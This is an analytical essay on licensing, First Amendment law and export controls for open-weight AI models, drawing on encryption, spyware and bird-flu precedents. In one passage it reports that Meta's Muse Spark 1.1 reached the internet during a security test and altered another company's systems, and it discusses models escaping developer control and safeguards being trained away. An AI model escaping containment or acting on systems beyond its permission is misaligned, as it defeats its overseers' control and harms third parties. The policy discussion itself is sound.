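Open-weight models have "no undo button," as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), so officials who approve a dangerous model can't take it back. If they hold back a harmless one, they can still approve it a few months later, though people go without its benefits in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to accept some unnecessary delays to avoid a dangerous release, provided that nobody else publishes an equivalent model while officials deliberate.

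### Tiers, tests and vetoes

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers. Small models for teaching would have open weights and anonymous users. The middle tier, for research and business models, would have some open weights and require some users to register. The public could not download frontier models, and only vetted organizations could use them. A regulator would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier indicated by any of these scores, so a model sold for classroom use could count as a frontier model if it was good at designing pathogens.

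The autonomy score, which runs from 0 to 4, would probably catch many models. A system that works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world gets a 3, which pushes it toward the frontier tier even if it is otherwise unremarkable. Many recent open-weight models can work this way if someone connects them to the right tools. The regulator would have to decide whether to score the weights, which do nothing by themselves, or the agent somebody could build from them. If it scored the agent, the scheme would come close to banning capable open-weight models.

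Özcan and colleagues also tie openness to demonstrated safety, but they describe more options between open and closed. A developer could let only credentialed researchers download a risky model, as some biomedical databases do with their data, or let them experiment on it without handling the weights. They base part of their case for common standards on an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek released, with few constraints, an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may well have been safer, but no one was required to check before DeepSeek released it.

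*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a broader scheme modeled on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Developers would have to argue that a model was safe before they began building it, and the government could then stop them at training, at the release of weights or at the opening of a hosted service. A lighter rule could require outside testing but leave the decision to the developer. The tests would produce information, but a company could still publish the weights after an alarming result.

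Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, licensed outside evaluators would assess models, and the government could stop the deployment of risky ones. A company could presumably go ahead unless officials objected. A late objection can still be useful for a hosted model, but it is nearly worthless once open weights have been released, even if it comes only a day late. The law would therefore also need a waiting period before release, which would make it much like a licensing requirement.

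### The voluntary review of summer 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers could then volunteer an unreleased model to find out whether it was capable enough for the government to want early access. Habtoor Research reports that this access could last up to thirty days before release. The order expressly did not authorize a mandatory license, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that it created a government measure of when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

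Companies soon had reason to treat the review as compulsory. Ten days after the order, Commerce sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable and Mythos offline. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and waited for the administration's approval in July before launching them broadly. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default," RANE (2026) reports. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls made the program voluntary in name only. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS.

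The administration reportedly finished its framework for the review in early August but did not publish it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) interprets the exemption as covering Chinese models too. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered.

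MacCarthy supports open models and opposes banning them as a class, but wants the government to review them like any others. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this should not exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 would face.

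Critics argue that reviewing safeguards is pointless when people can remove them, and MacCarthy gives the usual reply that closed models have the same weakness. That reply is adequate for protecting ordinary users but does little about a determined attacker. A better response is Toh and Jain's proposal that evaluators check whether an open model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. If they don't, evaluators can assess the model as though it had none. The reliability of such tests is a separate problem, but a review of open weights has to be more demanding than a review of a hosted model.

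The exemption therefore seems backward if the purpose is to prevent disasters. It also gives a developer that dislikes the review a reason to publish its weights, which is the hardest choice to reverse. The best defense of the exemption is probably NTIA's idea of testing closed models as an early warning, but officials would still need a way to act on the warning. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies, but concedes that facilities outside American jurisdiction are a real problem and hopes that cooperation with China could help.

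### The standard of proof in Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a model's release or use could be blocked under the draft only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

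The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal judge. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

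Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it. That may be quick enough for a hosted model, but a developer of open weights could post the file before Commerce had written its petition, unless the law also made developers wait. Press accounts of the draft mention no waiting period.

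The word "imminent" causes more trouble. Suppose evaluators find that a model without its safeguards could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. They know of nobody planning an attack, and anyone who tried would need months. A judge could reasonably find the risk foreseeable but not imminent. By the time an attack was imminent, the weights might have been on thousands of computers for a year. The draft's standard suits an emergency with a hosted model much better than a decision about whether to publish a model's weights.

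Hashim attributes the high bar to Anthropic's experience with the executive branch. The draft would probably have prevented the June letter, since Commerce would have had to go to court and no other agency could have suspended a model. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

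### Prior restraint

Any requirement to get a license before publishing would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterward. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked in his opinion whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers often treat that phrase as the test.

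In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government won an order from a federal judge in Wisconsin barring a magazine from printing what the magazine said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published the information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher doubt that the case would help the government much with AI, because the government already had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does. Officials who want to stop a release because of what a model may turn out to do would have a weaker argument.

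Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publishing particular material from a licensing system, which courts call an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept licensing systems more readily if they include certain procedural protections. Mark and Scher think a license for releasing weights would qualify as such a system, while a law that classified AI research as secret would count as an outright ban. A developer who was refused a license would no doubt argue that the refusal amounts to a ban.

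Whether a licensing rule survives in court also depends on whether it regulates expression or function. If the government restricts a file because of the ideas it conveys, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Governments usually lose under that test. They often win when the restriction is based on what a machine does with the file, because courts then usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial connection to an important interest.

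### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

The court cases most similar to a dispute over publishing weights come from the old export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department, which then licensed encryption exports, refused permission for both (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*), and Bernstein sued.

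In 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection just because it also runs on a computer. The panel also objected to the licensing procedure because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some decisions had no firm deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

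The panel ruled only on source code. Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying protection to object code, the machine-readable version, but Rozenshtein is right that the panel left that question open. The opinion also has no legal force, because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case. The government let Bernstein post the paper and code before the full court could rule.

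*Junger v. Daley* (2000) left a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his computer law course. The Commerce Department, by then in charge of licensing, required a license for the electronic files but not for a printed book chapter containing code. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government had meanwhile relaxed its rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement was lawful.

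*Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it guarantees only that a restriction on source code will get First Amendment review, and the government can still win. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

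### The 3D-printed gun files

In 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for making a mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether it needed an export license. The group sued in 2015 and asked for an injunction to let it post the files during the case. A federal judge in Texas refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

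The majority compared what each side stood to lose if the court got the temporary decision wrong, without deciding whether the files were speech. Defense Distributed would lose some time, but files posted online would never go away, so the harm to national security could be permanent. The dissenting judge thought the government was imposing a prior restraint.

This is almost exactly the argument for licensing weights, and a federal appeals court accepted it for files that anyone could copy. Mark and Scher count the case among those in which courts have upheld restrictions on software, which slightly overstates the ruling, because the Fifth Circuit decided only what should happen while the lawsuit went on. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish.

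Several states then sued to stop the settlement and later challenged the 2020 rules that put the Commerce Department in charge of the files. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed those rules to take effect because Congress had barred the judicial review the states wanted. No court in these cases finally decided whether the government may require a license to publish a file because of what a machine can make from it.

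### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but even an expert can't read billions of numbers and say what they mean. Weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Rozenshtein rejects the objection that people can learn a lot about a model by studying its weights, using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but if that made padlocks speech, nearly everything would be speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct.

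Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but most people can use a hosted one. If someone posted weights as a protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win if its interest was important and unrelated to the message.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view of language models. Paradis argues that their weights are data representing a huge collection of human speech, and that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose what goes into it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts will express a different outlook from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech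 as expression, even when algorithms do the curating, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of training data differently. Paradis also argues that weights can be protected even though people can't read them, because the music on a CD is protected and nobody can read the disc's etchings.

The comparison to a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD player reproduces a recording that somebody made, whereas a language model produces new text that may contradict its developer's opinions. Paradis concedes this difference but doubts that it matters under existing law. The Supreme Court justices may disagree. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* argues that the *NetChoice* opinions show almost every justice was skeptical about whether the use of AI tools counts as protected speech.

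Mark and Scher compare an AI system to a skyscraper, which has both an expressive design and purely functional parts such as elevator shafts. They conclude that the First Amendment is more likely to protect the algorithms for training and running a model than to protect its weights. The algorithms are much like Snuffle, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. Paradis thinks the weights are more likely to be protected than the algorithms, because algorithms are instructions and courts have let governments restrict instructions for things like making illegal drugs. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could require a license to publish a model's weights but would have more trouble requiring one for the accompanying code and technical paper. That difficulty would matter little in practice, because the code is of limited use without the weights.

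The argument that weights are functional seems stronger, at least for a rule about distributing the file. But there are other arguments for First Amendment protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on both the public's right to information and editorial control. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two coauthors accept that some laws regulating AI systems could be unconstitutional.

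### What the license measures

The criteria for a license could matter as much as the legal status of the weights. Mark and Scher warn that a court may see a mandatory safety test as a restriction on what language models can output, because such tests rely mostly on text.

The more precisely a license requirement targets dangerous knowledge, the more it looks like censorship. A requirement based on training compute would be fairly easy to defend as a rule about function, because compute has nothing to do with the content of a model's output, but it would also cover many harmless models. A requirement based on whether a model can explain how to make a virus targets the actual danger, but it invites strict scrutiny because it depends on the information the model conveys. A requirement based on cyber tests is probably safer legally, because breaking into a computer is an action.

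A license requirement could still survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent, only that the help could strengthen groups that used violence. That precedent is useful to a government that wants to restrict a capability nobody has yet misused. But the law in *Holder* covered help given to particular organizations, and someone who posts weights for everyone isn't working with any of them.

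### Protections a license would need

It is unclear whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Mark and Scher likewise advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. If courts later decide that weights are not speech, the government will have lost little by giving applicants a fair procedure.

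Mark and Scher draw four requirements from cases about film censorship, parade permits and similar licenses:

- **Stated criteria.** Officials need clear standards for approving or refusing a release, so that they can't punish a company they dislike.
- **A deadline.** The agency has to decide promptly, because a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal.
- **Court review.** An applicant must be able to take a refusal to a judge.
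- **The burden of proof.** The government has to justify refusing a license.

The summer review would do badly on this list. Its framework is secret and its benchmark is classified, so developers can't know what standard they have to meet. An ordinary export license is not much better, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to a similar limit on judicial review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model, including an open-weight one, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override the decision.

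The burden of proof is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the reason for licensing. Aircraft and drug regulators make the company show that its product is safe, and supporters of AI licensing want the same rule because nobody may know what a new model can do. But if weights are protected speech, the government has to justify refusing a license. A law could require the developer to hand over the model and its test results, then give officials a few weeks to approve the release or go to court. Anthropic's draft bill already has the government go to court. A version for open weights would add a waiting period and replace "imminent" with a standard that officials could prove was met before release, such as a test result showing that the model substantially helps a novice build a weapon.

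Even with good procedure, the agency would need legal authority to require a license. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorization for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. A Just Security essay on the June order predicts that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit that lacked plausible support in a statute. BIS has a better claim to authority than most agencies, since ECRA already lets it license exports and it could treat posting weights online as an export. A license covering purely domestic distribution would be much harder to base on ECRA.

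### The case that could settle it

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's other rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable is unlikely to resolve this, because it concerns a hosted model and the government's powers under ECRA.

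A more direct test would come if BIS narrowed the published exclusion so that it no longer covered weights, or if Congress required a license, and someone who wanted to post a model sued. The plaintiff might well be a university researcher or a small developer. Bernstein and Junger were both academics, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI complied with the government's demands in June. A researcher could bring a strong case by asking to release weights with the code and a paper, because the government would have to explain why it could restrict one part of a scientific publication. If the rule gave officials too much discretion, the researcher might be able to challenge it without first applying for a license.

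A judge could strike down the license requirement without deciding whether weights are speech, by ruling that the agency lacked authority or that the procedure was unfair. Congress or the agency could then fix the defect and try again. An appeals court, and probably the Supreme Court after it, would have to rule on the First Amendment claim to settle that question. The Supreme Court could also address it through another case about files for 3D-printed guns. If it held that the government may require a license to publish a file because of what a printer can make from it, a developer would have a hard time arguing that weights deserve more protection.

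## What earlier controls on code and research achieved

The lawsuits over encryption and gun files were about whether the government may restrict a file, and they provide little evidence of whether the restrictions did any good. The best evidence comes from three older controls, on encryption, hacking tools and a scientific paper about bird flu. All three covered things that people can copy almost for free and mostly use for peaceful purposes.

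### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which was already too few to keep messages secure. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

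Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions. President Clinton then moved them to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, except for products designed for military use, which a White House memorandum kept on the munitions list. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), presented the move as part of a plan to make stronger encryption easier for Americans to use. The rule relaxed export controls only slightly, letting companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery," a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys.

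The larger change came in January 2000, when a new rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from the main encryption controls after a review. Companies could sell stronger products to most private customers after a similar review. The rule also let programmers post "open source" encryption source code for anyone to download, as long as they charged no fee or royalty for commercial products made with it. Later instructions from the renamed Bureau of Industry and Security explained that programmers had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time of export.

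Under the 2000 rule, posting code where anyone could download it did not, by itself, count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited country. End-use controls on open weights would again raise the question of how much a developer has to know about who is downloading.

Under the present rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats public encryption source code as outside the Export Administration Regulations. Only code with "non-standard cryptography," which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods, still requires an email giving its web address. The Linux Foundation gives open-source developers the same explanation. BIS guidance describes the notice more broadly, as if all public encryption code needed one, so a cautious developer may send the email anyway, which takes a few minutes. The government learns what is online but gets no power to stop it, so the notice resembles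 the most lenient reading of China's automatic license.

The old controls did little to stop people abroad from getting strong encryption if they looked for it. Phil Zimmermann's email program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the source code of a later version from printed books, which American law let anyone export.

The controls had a much larger effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Netscape, then the leading browser, had a 128-bit edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else, and many Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. For these users, the controls delayed strong encryption by perhaps five years, from the first secure browsers in the mid-1990s until 2000.

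That delay may have been very useful to American intelligence agencies, but the public record doesn't show what they learned from it. Clinton's executive order on the transfer said that disclosing facts about foreign encryption products could reveal classified information. The order let the Commerce Department consider whether similar products were available abroad, but said the department "is not required" to lift a control for that reason.

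Some of the harm appeared much later. Many web servers still supported export-grade encryption years after the rules changed, and in March 2015 researchers announced an attack on these servers called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a weak 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. For about $100 in rented computing, the attacker could work out the secret part of the key and read the traffic. The National Security Agency's public website was among those at risk. Two months later, researchers announced a similar attack, Logjam, which worked on about 8 percent of the most popular sites offering encrypted connections.

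There is little public evidence that criminals made much use of either attack, and browser makers fixed the flaws quickly. But a rule meant to weaken foreigners' security still left American websites vulnerable 15 years after the government relaxed it. A control on weights would probably not leave this kind of flaw, because it would withhold a model instead of weakening it. A closer parallel would be a rule that led developers to publish deliberately limited models, which foreign hospitals and banks would use to defend themselves.

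### Intrusion software

In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for what they called "intrusion software." Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* explains that the targets were products known as "state trojans" or spyware, which governments buy to get into people's phones and computers.

The definition described what the software does. It covered software specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections, if it could also extract or change data, or change the way a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. This was supposed to catch the companies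 that sell complete spyware systems and spare ordinary researchers, who handle malicious code all the time.

Defenders, however, do many of the same things as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves that it is serious by writing an exploit, a short piece of code that gets past the program's protections and runs instructions the researcher chooses. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and these testers use tools that generate and deliver exploits. Such tools work in much the same way whether a bank's security team or a secret police force uses them.

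BIS proposed an American version of the controls in May 2015. *The Government Contractor*, a legal newsletter, reported that exports to every destination except Canada would require a license, with almost no exceptions for the new entries on systems and software. It also reported that the existing entry 4E001 would now cover technology required to develop intrusion software. That could include a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* adds that companies would have had to supply more information with their applications and would have faced a fairly strict licensing policy.

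BIS received nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile. Collin Anderson (2015), a computer scientist, filed joint comments with groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licenses because its engineers discuss vulnerabilities with colleagues in many countries. The exclusion for published material also favored public disclosure over private reporting. A researcher in Texas who posted a working exploit publicly would need no license, but might need one to send it privately to a software company in Germany so the company could fix the flaw first. Responsible researchers prefer to report privately because publication also informs attackers.

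BIS never put the proposal into force. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar, and in December 2017 the members agreed to changes. The main change exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response." Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. Incident response means sharing the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the entries on systems and software by replacing "operation" and "communication" with "command and control," which describes how someone runs spyware on a victim's device.

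BIS issued its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The rule added a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send most of these items to most countries. The exception is narrower for government customers in countries of concern to the United States, and it does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the item will be used to break into systems without permission.

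The repair worked by keeping the entry's description of what the software does but making the need for a license depend largely on who gets the software and why. This makes sense when a researcher in Texas emails a company in Germany. It would be much less useful for an open-weight model that can find and exploit software flaws, because people would download it for all sorts of purposes. China's draft entry on AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities may have the same problem.

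The control's effect on spyware companies is also hard to measure. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich company, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a license, so the control at least made a prosecution possible. But governments could still buy spyware easily enough that the United States put the Israeli company NSO Group on the Entity List in November 2021. Both actions were against identifiable sellers with customers and contracts.

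### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Ferrets' respiratory systems are much like ours, so the new virus might have been able to spread between people too. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained similar results. *Science* was considering Fouchier's paper and *Nature* was considering Kawaoka's.

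An American biosecurity advisory board first recommended that two bird flu papers leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. In March 2012, it reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both in full, though it split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that American and Dutch export controls applied to the papers while publication was on hold. The board needed special licenses from both governments before foreign experts at its meeting could read the new versions, and those experts had to return their paper copies afterward. Export controls could also apply to model weights released only to vetted researchers, because those weights would not be published.

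The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export license even to submit the paper to *Science*. Ministers explained why in a letter of April 19, printed in the Dutch lower house's file on the case, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Tweede Kamer, 2012). European law required a license to export the virus or detailed information on how to develop or produce it, and the manuscript contained such information. Submitting it without a license could have meant up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

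The government held a meeting of international experts on April 23. Fouchier applied for the license under protest the next day and received it on April 27. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, a short letter to parliament, State Secretary Bleker (2012) cited the American board's advice and the American government's decision to follow it. The ministry said in a fuller statement that it had also weighed health, safety, the freedom to publish and the views of other experts. *Science* published Fouchier's paper in June, about a month after Kawaoka's appeared online in *Nature*. American officials had not used export controls to decide whether Kawaoka could publish.

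### What the Dutch courts decided

Fouchier and the medical center sued over whether they had needed a license. They relied on the two exceptions in the European rules, for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research." Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* gives the fullest account of the arguments. Fouchier said that the methods had been in the scientific literature since 2000 and that the team only wanted to understand how flu viruses come to spread through the air. The government replied that familiar methods had produced new results, and that the individual experiments had practical aims even if the overall project was basic research.

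In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both points. The court found that the team had made choices that led to entirely new results, so the findings were not already public. It also thought that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal," in the words of CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Scientists, it held, could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. The court read the exceptions narrowly because the main purpose of the rules was to stop the spread of weapons. It accepted that licensing could delay science but gave priority to security.

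In mid-2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's decision without saying whether the exceptions applied. It found that Fouchier no longer had anything to gain from the case, since the license had come without conditions. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the result meant that the lower court should never have taken the case. After three years of argument there was still no binding answer, and a scientist who gets a license quickly may never be able to get a court to provide one.

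The European Commission has since taken a position close to the district court's. Its non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) says that intending to make something public does not put it in the public domain, and that releasing a listed item that is not yet public could break the law if done without authorization. On the Commission's reading, the public-domain exception covers later copies but not the first upload.

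If the European Union put model weights on its control list, it might be able to require a license for a first release without changing its public-domain exception, whereas BIS would have to narrow the American one. The EU's exception for basic research would probably not help developers much either. The Commission suggests using a nine-level scale of how close a technology is to practical use. Results from the first two levels generally count as basic research, those from the next two need case-by-case review, and anything higher does not count. A finished model that people can download and use would be well above the fourth level. The exception also covers only technology, so it would not apply if the EU listed weights as software.

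### Whether the license was worth having

The license did not change what Fouchier published, but it gave the Dutch government a reason to consult experts and time to do so. It also showed that the government was unprepared. In September 2012, ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they had no policy for handling dual-use research at the funding, research or publication stage.

One license took three days, but a general requirement would be a heavier burden. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. Most of these papers presumably pose little danger, but because the list names pathogens, officials might need to check a paper on vaccines as well as one on making a virus spread more easily.

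*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) objects that officials could only refuse the license or allow full publication. It proposes a permit for "targeted export," which would let scientists send sensitive findings to selected recipients. This resembles giving vetted researchers access to a risky model, but it is probably harder to do with a paper, because anyone who reads a method has learned it.

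Fouchier had already shown that the bird flu virus could spread between ferrets when officials considered his paper. Twelve board members still favored publishing the findings and six opposed it, because they disagreed about how well public health agencies could use the findings and how easily someone else could misuse them. Officials might therefore have much the same argument about whether to allow a model's release even after its capability has been demonstrated.

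Misusing a paper also takes a lot of practical skill that the paper doesn't describe. Enemark mentions research on weapons programs suggesting that such skill is hard to pass on. A language model may supply some of what a paper leaves out, because it can answer follow-up questions and help someone work out what went wrong.

### How far these cases apply to frontier models

In all three cases, the burden fell most heavily on people who were easy to find and inclined to obey, such as browser companies, security researchers and a university hospital. The controls may still have been useful, since a delay can be very valuable even if it affects only some people, and a history of encryption policy won't include the benefits of a secret intelligence program. But supporters of a control on weights can't cite any of these cases as a clear success. The harms are much better documented than the benefits,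 partly because companies and scientists complain in public and intelligence agencies don't.

The cases also suggest that the first version of a rule is likely to be wrong, and that fixing it takes years. The American government took more than three years to get from the encryption transfer to the open-source provision, and Wassenaar took four to exempt the reporting of software flaws. Either delay would be a long time in AI. A rule on weights would probably do less damage if it included exceptions for research and defense from the start, or if it expired unless BIS renewed it.

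The comparison with encryption is weakest when it comes to the resources needed to build each technology. Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student. In the 1990s, protesters wore T-shirts printed with a few lines of code that carried out RSA, a strong encryption method whose mathematics was public. No export control could have stopped competent programmers abroad from writing their own ciphers. But training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. Gomes cites 2025 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent.

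A government that wanted to keep a new model from becoming public would therefore have to deal with far fewer developers than there were people who could write a cipher in 1996. This makes controlling the first release of weights more promising than the history of encryption suggests, but it doesn't make later copies easier to control. Mistakenly refusing a release would also do more harm, because programmers abroad could replace an American cipher that the government held back, but very few could replace a frontier model.

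## Whether controls can hold when equivalent models exist abroad

Few developers could supply a substitute for a frontier model that the United States held back, but several of them are Chinese and publish their weights. Export lawyers use the term "foreign availability" when an equivalent item exists abroad that a control cannot reach. Part 768 of the EAR lets companies ask BIS to drop certain national security controls on this ground. They must show that the foreign item is available in fact, comparable in quality, and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective.

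A foreign factory may make only fifty gravity meters a year, so quantity matters in judging whether foreign supply undermines a control on them. One upload of a weights file can supply everyone, so for AI models the dispute is almost entirely about quality. The best open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months. If an American laboratory doesn't publish a frontier model, the public therefore has to wait roughly until someone abroad publishes one as good.

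How much the wait for an equivalent model matters depends on who is waiting. A rival state can train its own model, steal the weights, distill a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. A criminal group has fewer options, though it can use stolen accounts and any open model. An ordinary user, such as a hospital's IT department, has the fewest, because it obeys the law and its managers may forbid Chinese models. The claim that one country's control is useless is strongest for rival states, and for everyone else it becomes true only once somebody publishes an equivalent.

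### How far open models trail closed ones

The estimate of four to seven months that Hedlin cites comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

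The institute also ran models on simulated computer networks. One requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The four-month and seven-month gaps come from different kinds of test, so they are not a margin of error.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested models on far fewer networks than short tasks. None of the networks had active defenders, so success on them doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. The testers also didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, not how far open models trail in biology.

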